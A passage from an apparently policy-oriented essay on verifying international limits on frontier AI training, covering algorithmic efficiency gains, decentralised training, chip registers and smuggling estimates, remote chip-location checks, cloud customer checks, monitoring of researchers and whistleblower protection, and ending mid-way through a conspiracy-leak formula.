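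A deeper objection is that no single yearly rate exists. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 could come from two innovations. One was the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more at larger scale, so a group that trains small models would have gained much less than the average suggests. The evidence is partly an extrapolation, but if the paper is right, the tables of yearly improvement overstate how quickly small groups are catching up.

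Large savings in computing time do happen. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse. Meta trained its model with 30.8 million hours on H100 chips. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million hours on the H800, a weaker chip, although some people doubt its figures.

Suppose that a capability takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today. After three years at threefold annual progress, it would take 27 times less:

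5 × 10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP

At sixfold annual progress, it would take 216 times less:

5 × 10^26 ÷ 6^3 ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The table shows how many H100s a developer would need to finish the run in 90 days, at the same 40% efficiency as in the earlier examples.

| Annual progress | Compute needed after three years | H100s for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 160,000 |
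| 3 times | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 6,000 |
| 6 times | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 740 |
| 16 times | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 40 |
| 60 times | 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP | 1 |

I would not take the last row as a forecast, because nobody has shown that such a rate could last three years.

Even threefold progress would bring the run below 10,000 chips, the size at which satellite detection begins to fail. At sixfold progress, it would fit in a building that looks like a hospital from above. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing performance a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Combined with threefold algorithmic progress, this would cut the cost of a $500 million run to about $8 million in three years.

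### Followers who don't need to train

A follower may not need to train a model, because developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. By rough estimates, the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, though the gap in practical usefulness may be larger than test scores suggest.

If that lag held when somebody built a human-level system, an equivalent would be publicly available within months, long before small groups could afford to train their own. The public version would be easy to copy. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that the parameters of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few.

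The lag depends on decisions by a fairly small number of companies, though, which could stop publishing their best models. A monitor can identify these companies, so publication is easier to watch than secret training. It is also much harder to reverse, because nobody can verify that everyone who downloaded a model has deleted it.

### Where the ideas come from

Limiting compute might slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need chips to test their ideas. Barnett estimated how much compute this testing takes by cataloguing 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adding up the compute in the experiments that each original paper described. About half of the innovations needed no more than the equivalent of eight H100s. The experiments behind the transformer ran on one machine with eight much older chips and used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which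 a single H100 could now perform in a little over a day.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Scarcity might even push researchers towards methods that need less compute, and such methods help small groups.

Barnett's count leaves out failed experiments, which researchers rarely publish, and much of the later work of testing whether ideas work in large models. It also leaves out secret innovations at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers clusters of eight H100s effectively undetectable, but notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scales. The larger tests needed are easier to detect. Hardware requirements are also growing. If Barnett's trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will need around 1,000 H100s.

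This reply is convincing for a group trying to advance the frontier on its own, but less so for followers, who can wait for a large developer to test an idea and publish the result.

### Training spread over many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed training, in which a developer spreads a run over several clusters, from decentralised training, in which volunteers or strangers contribute their own machines. People often confuse the two in policy debates.

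Training a model across many sites requires a way to reduce communication between them. Normally, the chips in a training run exchange results after every batch of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years. A method called DiLoCo lets each site train its own copy of the model on up to 500 batches before the sites combine their changes, which cuts communication by a factor of up to 500. This makes training somewhat less efficient, and the loss grows with the number of sites. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to reach the same performance.

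Large companies are interested in distributed training because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind method for training across distant data centres. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI outlines a run across a dozen sites with a combined 10 gigawatts, but expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. This kind of training doesn't increase the number of actors who can build frontier AI, because only a very rich organisation could own the sites.

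Decentralised training could increase the number of people able to build advanced AI, and it has made progress in 2026. In March, *Covenant-72B* (2026) reported a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who could join without permission. Its developers say it is substantially larger than any previous run of its kind. In July, *Agora* (2026) reported an 8.6-billion-parameter model that 330 contributors trained over 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics cards, without any of them ever holding the whole model.

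These runs are still small. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the fragments of text that the model learns from. The Agora model learned from 500 billion tokens:

6 × 8.6 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^11 ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP

A hundred H100s in a shipping container could do that in about a week.

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. Their compute had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, so they would need five and a half years to catch up even if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that these networks can gather enough machines this decade.

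It is easier for decentralised training runs to match today's best capability than to catch up with the frontier, which keeps advancing. If these runs kept growing 20-fold a year and the compute needed for today's best capability fell threefold a year, the gap would shrink by a factor of 60 a year, and a thousandfold gap would close in about 20 months. Including the sixfold efficiency loss, it would take about two years. The runs probably won't keep growing this fast, since they started from a tiny base, but the calculation shows why a network can become a problem for a monitor while still far behind the frontier.

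A secret project would probably link several hidden clusters that it controls rather than recruit strangers over the internet. Barnett's suggested responses include limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data, though he admits that a competent adversary might evade the providers.

### How many actors a threshold would cover

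The treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten collected would cover very different numbers of actors because their compute limits differ. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues set the limit at 10^25. Two other proposals, one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and one by Anthony Aguirre, set it at 10^27. None of the collected proposals has a ban at 10^26, the figure the American government used in its AI Diffusion Framework, a set of export rules it later withdrew.

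The table gives rough guesses, based on cost, of how many actors could carry out a run at each limit. The costs assume a rental price of $2.50 per H100 per hour. The counts include cloud companies and governments that have the means but have never trained such a model.

| Limit (FLOP) | Where it comes from | H100s for a 90-day run | Rental cost (estimate) | Actors with the means (rough guess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
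| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 320,000 | $1.7 billion | 5–15 |
| 10^26 | AI Diffusion Framework | 32,000 | $170 million | 15–50 |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 3,200 | $17 million | 100–500 |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | 320 | $1.7 million | Thousands |

Forecasts of the number of models give only a partial check on the number of developers, which will be smaller because one company can release several models. Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If a threshold stays fixed, the number of actors it covers grows.

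A high limit applies to few actors, but it soon stops being useful. A ban above 10^27 FLOP would not cover the example capability, which takes 5 × 10^26 today. A ban above 10^25 would keep that capability out of reach for about three and a half years if the compute it needs falls threefold each year, or a little over two years if it falls sixfold. A ban above 10^24 would keep it out of reach for about five and a half or three and a half years at those rates, but would apply to thousands of organisations.

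Scher and colleagues would also monitor training above 10^22 FLOP and clusters larger than 16 H100s. These thresholds would cover university departments and small companies as well as large ones. A treaty could slow the decline in the compute needed for training by restricting research into more efficient methods, and Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need such restrictions. He thinks algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse, since people cannot unlearn a published method.

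### Why small groups are a different problem

A monitor can send inspectors to ten companies, but not to every group that might own a hundred chips, because it doesn't know who they are. To find them, it would have to collect information about a whole population, nearly all of whom are doing nothing wrong.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the best-known argument for monitoring everyone. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Only a few people would want to destroy a city, but civilisation might not survive unless states could stop nearly all of them in advance. He describes an extreme form of policing in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious.

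If small groups could build catastrophically dangerous AI, the argument would apply to them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 groups had the means, 1% of them tried, and the monitor caught 99% of the attempts. Even at that generous detection rate, one of the hundred attempts would succeed. Societies tolerate far higher failure rates in ordinary policing because most crimes do limited damage.

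Bostrom also gives reasons against such surveillance. A government that could see everything could crush opposition, and a tyranny with these tools might last a very long time. He says the surveillance might be necessary if the world turns out to be vulnerable, but he does not claim to have shown that the world is vulnerable.

The case is weaker for AI than for his imaginary bomb, at least for now. Training still takes specialised chips, so a monitor can start with the people who have many of them and leave everyone else alone. Small groups would also reach a given capability years after the frontier developers, which would give governments time to prepare defences, although some kinds of attack may have no good defence. Both advantages shrink as the required compute falls. If someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card, chip records would no longer narrow the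 search, and governments would have to choose between watching nearly everyone and accepting that some attempts will succeed.

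## Accounting for AI chips from factory to data centre

Chip records can narrow the search for AI projects because very few companies can manufacture AI chips. A government with a complete register of these chips could ask each owner to show its chips and investigate the owners who couldn't, rather than examine every building that gives off heat.

### The companies that make AI chips

Chip factories use light to print circuits onto silicon. The finest circuits require extreme-ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that print with it. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the world's most advanced processors. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside it that supply data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate production of this memory. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a single package, and Koopmanschap and Barten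 see no other packager of comparable scale. They conclude that governments could track every new AI chip, or halt production if tracking failed. They also think that a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today, because such factories are too large and complex.

China is building its own supply chain. It can't buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so its factories use older deep-ultraviolet ones. IFP says the United States and its allies still don't restrict these older machines countrywide. Chinese companies are also starting to make high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper, after official Nvidia exports paused. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expects $12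 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 production at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power, and projects a share of around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's best chip has roughly half the performance of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. But for every ten million H100-equivalents that Nvidia makes, 4% would be 400,000, enough to fill four of the 100,000-chip data centres in the earlier example. A register without China's cooperation could therefore cover nearly all of the world's production and still miss the factories that most worry the US government.

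Chips also have to be tracked after they leave the factory, because production counts show little about who ends up using them. IFP estimates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI computing power, but only about a tenfold advantage in access to it. China narrows the gap through approved purchases, smuggling, cloud rental and possibly orders that front companies in other countries place with TSMC and Samsung.

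### How a chip register would work

The accounts begin with a count of finished chips, which inspectors can check against deliveries of components from other companies. An H100 has five working stacks of memory, so a packaging plant that received a million stacks should have produced about 200,000 H100s, minus any breakages. If the plant reported 150,000, it would have to explain what happened to the other 250,000 stacks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) announced public estimates of how many wafers and how much packaging and memory the leading chip designers use. A government could demand the delivery records themselves.

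Each chip gets a register entry with its serial number, type and owner, and the seller reports every transfer. In the system that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, tracking continues until the chip is installed in a monitored facility, and states normally refuse transfers to anyone outside the agreement. Seven of the eight proposals they compare include a register of chip locations. IFP suggests a narrower American version, in which chipmakers would keep track of their customers and the Commerce Department's export control bureau would compile the register.

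Inspectors also have to confirm that the chips are where the register puts them. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Retired chips need checking too, because an owner could otherwise hide working chips by reporting them as broken. Inspectors would want to see the broken chips or watch someone destroy them.

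After all this, the monitor can work out how many chips each owner is missing:

missing chips = opening stock + chips received − chips passed on − confirmed retirements − chips counted

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia found about 86,000 when it checked the company's sites. Reporters suspect that the roughly 50,000 chips unaccounted for went to China. This is unproven, but the gap gives investigators a specific company to question.

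Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation at plants that handle uranium and plutonium, and call the result "material unaccounted for". Much of the material is powder or liquid, which nobody can measure perfectly. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. At a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth, even if nobody has stolen anything. Chips are whole objects with serial numbers, so inspectors can in principle count them exactly. But chips are harder to control in one respect, because a developer can use them remotely while they stay in another country, whereas a state must possess plutonium to put it in a bomb.

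### Who owns the chips now

No global register of AI chips exists, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* suggests what one might contain. It estimates total sales from company accounts and analysts' reports, then divides them among the buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten take a world total of 20.2 million from it. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these, or 78%, to named companies. Chinese companies as a group held 1.12 million, and other owners the remaining 3.36 million.

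Koopmanschap and Barten use "chips" to mean H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The number of physical chips is different, since one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

The ownership figures are for the end of 2025, and the stock has grown since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would bring the total to about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, a tenth of the world's stock at the start of the year.

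The ownership data are also less precise than they look. In April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) disclosed and corrected a bookkeeping mistake it had found, which had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. The mistake had inflated the total by about a million H100-equivalents, enough to fill ten data centres of 100,000 H100s each. If the figure of 20.2 million predates the correction, the true total was nearer 19 million.

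The 3.36 million in other hands belong to small cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories and ordinary businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of them, leaving about a million with no known owner. They use this figure as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The figure is a judgement about what investigators could find, and nobody has done the tracing.

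Ownership of AI chips is becoming more concentrated, which should help a monitor. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But total compute grew so quickly that everyone else also held several times as much as before, despite their smaller share. A monitor could therefore account for a larger percentage of the world's chips even as the number it couldn't account for rose.

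Epoch AI's data on chip ownership don't show who is training models, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. The data also don't record where the chips are.

### How accurate a register would have to be

A register that lost track of 1% of the stock at the end of 2025 would be missing about 200,000 H100-equivalents. At the 40% efficiency assumed in the earlier examples, they could perform the following amount of computation in a year:

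200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP

This is two and a half times the highest limit in the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten collected. For each limit discussed earlier, the table shows how many missing chips would be enough to reach it in one year.

| Limit (FLOP) | H100-equivalents needed for one year | Share of the 20.2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 79,000 | 0.4% |
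| 10^26 | 7,900 | 0.04% |
| 10^25 | 790 | 0.004% |
| 10^24 | 79 | 0.0004% |

The table assumes the worst case, in which one developer has all the missing chips and can connect them. In practice, many would be in storage, under repair or recorded wrongly by careless companies. A monitor should worry much more about 8,000 chips missing from one buyer than about one chip missing from each of 8,000 buyers.

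A register could enforce a limit of 10^27 FLOP with an error rate that careful accounting might achieve. For a limit of 10^25, only about one chip in 25,000 could go missing, and for 10^24, a single stolen lorryload would be enough to break the limit. The permitted share also shrinks as the stock grows. With 50 million H100-equivalents in the world, the 79,000 that could go missing under the 10^27 limit would be less than 0.2%.

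### What smuggling reveals

American export controls show how well governments can track chips without a register. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

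Epoch AI combined two estimates to get this figure. One starts from chips allegedly diverted to smugglers, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents across indictments and news reports. Nearly 90% of these come from Megaspeed and from the case against people at Supermicro, an American server maker, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers. To account for unnoticed smuggling, Epoch AI assumed that investigators had detected about 25% of the total, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. If every allegation were true, 80% detection would imply about 350,000 H100-equivalents in total, and 10% would imply 2.8 million. Epoch AI also discounts the allegations, since some may be false and some chips may never have arrived. In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors explicitly allege only that $510 million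 worth of servers reached China. With these adjustments, the median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents.

The other estimate, about 700,000, is based on sales inside China, where reselling these chips is legal. It multiplies the number of sellers by the quantity each one handles. The American think tank CNAS (2025) used a similar method for 2024. Its researchers found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces, with a combined stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they consider the data patchy and probably unreliable. They estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled that year, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000.

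An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, close to Epoch AI's figure. This agreement is only weak support, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed some of its assumptions.

Trade records also provide evidence of possible chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. The gap therefore doesn't prove smuggling, but it is large enough to help investigators decide where to look.

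One reason for these losses is that a sale often leaves only the first buyer's name on record. Nvidia and other chipmakers count a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler such as Supermicro. A single inspection isn't always enough to prevent diversion. One Chinese broker arranged a $120 million order, large enough that Nvidia required a visit to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly, but Epoch AI still lists the broker's 2,400 chips among the alleged diversions. A register would have to record later transfers as well as the first sale, and someone would have to keep checking where the chips were.

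### Checking a chip's location remotely

Visiting every data centre is slow, so several proposals would determine roughly where chips are remotely. A trusted server sends a chip a random number. The chip signs it with a private key, a secret code unique to that chip, and sends it back, while the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

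Timing a chip's replies to a server in Singapore would be enough to check that a chip exported to Malaysia had not gone to China. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could reply in as little as 3 milliseconds. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, a reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster. A slow reply might mean only that the network is congested, though, and a chip that never replies could be hidden, broken or switched off.

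Scher and Thiergart identify the private key as the main weakness. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could put it in a cheap device in Malaysia and have it answer the location checks while the chip ran elsewhere. They think existing chips need better protection against tampering before states can rely on such checks. The method would also need newly made chips or an extra processor alongside old ones. Its main advantage is that the inspecting state doesn't have to enter the data centre and learns only the chip's general location.

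The Chip Security Act would require something like this in the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). The indictment of a Supermicro co-founder the week before had made the issue more urgent (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). An earlier text of the bill (House Rules Committee, 2025) would have given the Commerce Department a year after the bill became law to start requiring location verification on advanced chips before export.

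Neither chamber had passed the bill on its own by mid-July 2026, but *Tech* (2026), a news item from Senator Banks's office, reported that it was likely to be included in the Senate's annual defence bill, along with two related bills on chip exports and chipmaking equipment. In its later report on the July letter from AI company employees, IFP was still urging Congress to pass the bill. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a separate bill that would set up a whistleblower programme for chip smuggling, has got further. The Senate passed it unanimously in May, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026).

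The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location verification would give attackers a new way into the systems that use American chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that the alternatives are worse, because without such checks the government must either restrict exports broadly or accept a lot of smuggling. The security worry is reasonable, but how serious it is depends on the design. A component that can only sign a number and send it back is much less useful to an attacker than one that can shut the chip down.

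Even if it passes, the Chip Security Act won't create a global register of AI chips, because it covers only exports. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. The US government would learn more about chips abroad, but the act would give China no information about the much larger American stock. A treaty between the two countries would have to cover chips in the United States as well as those abroad.

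### Customers who rent

A developer that can't buy chips can often rent them. American rules generally allow Chinese companies to use advanced chips in foreign data centres, with some restrictions on who uses them and for what purpose. According to IFP, the White House claims that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, which it considers the best Chinese model, on Nvidia's GB300 chips through cloud services in Thailand. If so, even a perfect register of chip owners and locations would not have revealed this use, because the chips were with their lawful owners in the right country.

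Nobody outside the cloud companies seems to know how much compute Chinese developers rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* mainly concludes that the amount is unknown. It gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, where the upper figure is a ceiling on what might be available. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented capacity, and reaches a total of about 2.7 million, more than twice what Epoch AI's ownership data show for China. A ChinaTalk colleague worked backwards from how much computing China's AI industry seems to do and got 2.8 million, but warned that both estimates might be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

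Customer checks would fill much of this gap. Banks already have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious payments. A cloud company would similarly verify who was renting its chips and who owned that customer, and would report unusually large orders. It already measures each customer's use for billing. It can also cut off a customer immediately, which a chipmaker can't do after a sale. Yet only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include customer checks for compute providers.

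These checks would need to work across companies. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s. If a developer rented 3,200 from each of ten providers under different names, the run would be somewhat less efficient, but each provider would see only enough activity for 10^25 FLOP and wouldn't notice a problem. Somebody would have to combine the providers' reports and work out which shell companies had the same owner. Providers in countries outside the agreement might not report at all. Finding out what a customer computed would take a different kind of check, because its name and bill don't show that.

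### Chips sold before the register existed

The biggest weakness of a register is that it would start with tens of millions of H100-equivalents already in use. Some of their owners would have a reason not to declare them.

The usual reply is that this problem will go away on its own, because old chips wear out and new ones soon outnumber them. If the total stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the same rate as the quarterly chip sales that Epoch AI tracks, and every new chip went on the register, the old chips would make up 40% of the world's compute after one year and about 6% after three.

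This is a good reply if the worry is that someone will use hidden chips to overtake the frontier. A hidden fleet that can't buy replacements will fall behind companies that more than double their compute each year. It is a poor reply if the worry is that someone will reach a fixed level of capability. Suppose a state hides 200,000 H100s and a fifth of the remaining ones fail each year, a rate chosen only for illustration. After three years, about 100,000 still work. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, those survivors can do what would have taken about 2.8 million H100s at the start:

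200,000 × 0.8^3 × 3^3 ≈ 2.8 million

A hidden stock of chips becomes less useful over time only if the chips fail faster than algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, two-thirds of the chips would have to fail every year just to cancel the gain. The argument that hidden chips would fall behind the frontier also would not hold under a treaty that stopped frontier development.

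A monitor therefore has to look for the old chips instead of waiting for them to fail. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem when states joined the inspection system after they had already made nuclear material, and had to reconstruct past production from records and physical evidence. South Africa gave them years of production records, which they used to check its declaration. In North Korea, samples they took in 1992 suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted.

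A few companies sold most of the AI chips and still have the invoices, which would help investigators trace them. Epoch AI traced 78% of the stock of chips without any power to demand documents, and rewards for informants could help investigators find the rest. A fleet of 200,000 H100s would draw around 260 megawatts, so its owner would have to split it among many sites to hide it from satellites.

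Tracing chips gets harder the longer governments wait to start a register. At the current rate of growth, they would have to trace about 50 million H100-equivalents if they started at the end of 2026, and about 125 million if they started a year later.

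## Watching the people with the skills

A government that loses track of some chips might still notice which researchers have gone to work with them. Few people know how to advance frontier AI, and most of them work for companies that are well known in the field. But it is harder to keep a register of people than of chips. Universities train more researchers every year, and knowing where a researcher works doesn't show what she is working on.

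### How many people there are to watch

Scher's 2026 paper on how governments could verify a ban on some kinds of AI research puts the number of people relevant to frontier development in the thousands or tens of thousands. It draws on rough estimates by Scher and colleagues, which depend heavily on who is included. The technical staff of frontier AI companies number in the thousands, but counting every software engineer and everyone at the AI chip companies brings the total to tens of millions. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall figure.

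The narrow count is more useful to a monitor who fears a secret project using today's methods, because large training runs take experience that few people outside those companies have. But it leaves out former employees and academics, and it doesn't help against a new approach that needs few chips, which could come from someone not on any list. Scher expects poorly funded rogue researchers to make progress slowly or through such an approach, if they make any.

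A ban would leave fewer people to watch, because most people obey the law and investors avoid illegal businesses. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If 20,000 people had the skills beforehand and the number doing the research fell in proportion, between 200 and 2,000 would continue.

Scher lists 28 methods that could help verify such a ban. Eight are for finding covert projects, and nearly all of these rely on what people know, say or write down. He ranks whistleblowers first among them.

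### When scientists stop publishing

In early 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to one of his discoveries. Two years earlier, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had found that uranium atoms sometimes split without an outside trigger. He found no response. American and British journals had been full of papers on nuclear fission in 1939, but had since almost stopped printing them, and well-known physicists no longer wrote about the subject. Flyorov concluded that the work had become secret because somebody was trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so.

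He was right. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back their papers on fission. Flyorov could infer this because the field had been busy and open, which made the lack of papers suspicious. But he couldn't work out from it where the project was or how far it had got, and he noticed it more than a year after the papers stopped appearing. Soviet spies had already reported on British bomb research in 1941, in much more detail.

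Silence from AI researchers would be harder to interpret. In 2023, OpenAI published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4, and gave competition as one of its reasons. When companies routinely keep their methods secret, a hidden government project leaves no obvious gap in the journals. A sudden silence from a developer that normally publishes, such as DeepSeek, would be more informative, although the company might only have begun to worry about its rivals.

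A treaty could weaken the signal further. Under one of Scher's 28 methods, an authority would review sensitive research before publication. If it held back most frontier papers, researchers complying with the treaty would publish as little as those violating it.

Employment records could help to distinguish researchers who may have joined a secret project from those who stopped publishing for ordinary reasons. If a researcher stops publishing after joining a bank, the silence is easy to explain. If fifteen specialists in distributed training left their jobs in the same year and none had a visible new employer, a monitor would have reason to ask questions. Scher suggests that governments could also look for signs of hiring in financial records.

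*China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype "watchboard" for following one country's researchers through public sources. Hannas, Chang and colleagues work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Their software regularly searches for 100 to 200 terms in Chinese and English, including the names of selected scientists, and alerts analysts to matches. It searches a database of people and institutions, a large collection of scholarly papers, and news and web pages.

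The system's one reported success involves Xiamen University in China. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had removed an AGI programme there from its 2017 survey. When Hannas and colleagues searched again in 2021, they found a revived AI institute and 93 papers co-written by Xiamen researchers and the technology company Tencent. They say they found no "hot" AGI programme, but they think the university was moving back towards one.

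The CSET analysts also report that they overlooked AI work in Wuhan, despite having followed Chinese AI for years. They hadn't noticed that Wuhan University's School of Information Management published more AI papers in Chinese journals in 2020 than all but one other Chinese institution. They had seen a grant of over $10 million to a brain-mapping project in the city, but had left it out of their totals because it was so much larger than the other grants. They also missed the opening of a large AI computing centre there in May 2021.

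A watchboard like this mostly finds organisations that want attention, because it searches what they choose to publish. It is also slow to find newcomers. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, but its parent, a hedge fund called High-Flyer, had reportedly bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips by then. Someone checking sales records would have noticed High-Flyer sooner than someone searching for papers on general AI.

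### Whistleblowers and their protection

Someone inside a secret project can tell a monitor what the chips are for, which is very hard to learn from outside. Scher proposes secure and anonymous channels for reports, large rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He models the rewards on a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. The Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects because of their reports, and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

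Paying whistleblowers a percentage of the penalties wouldn't work against a secret government project, since nobody could collect a fine from it. Other governments would have to fund the rewards, which would need to be large to tempt highly paid senior engineers. Smaller rewards could tempt the project's electricians and security guards, who earn much less and might notice enough to justify an inspection.

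Legal protection for AI whistleblowers is recent and narrow. A California law in force since January 2026 protects employees with certain safety responsibilities at frontier developers from being punished by their employer for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. Senator Chuck Grassley proposed federal protection in 2025 with his AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

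Employment law does little to protect an engineer who exposes a secret project run by their own government. In 1986, Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. Someone in his position needs a safe country to go to, preferably before the disclosure becomes public.

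In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say that whistleblower programmes are simple enough for states to introduce now, whereas methods that rely on special chips or sensors need more research. They are less sure how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many accomplices a violator has and how loyal they are.

### How likely a secret is to leak

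The number of accomplices and their loyalty are the main variables in a model by Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. Grimes, a physicist, wanted to show that a very large conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, would soon fall apart. If the number of insiders stays constant and leaks are rare, his model simplifies to:

chance of exposure = 1 − e^(−N × p × t)

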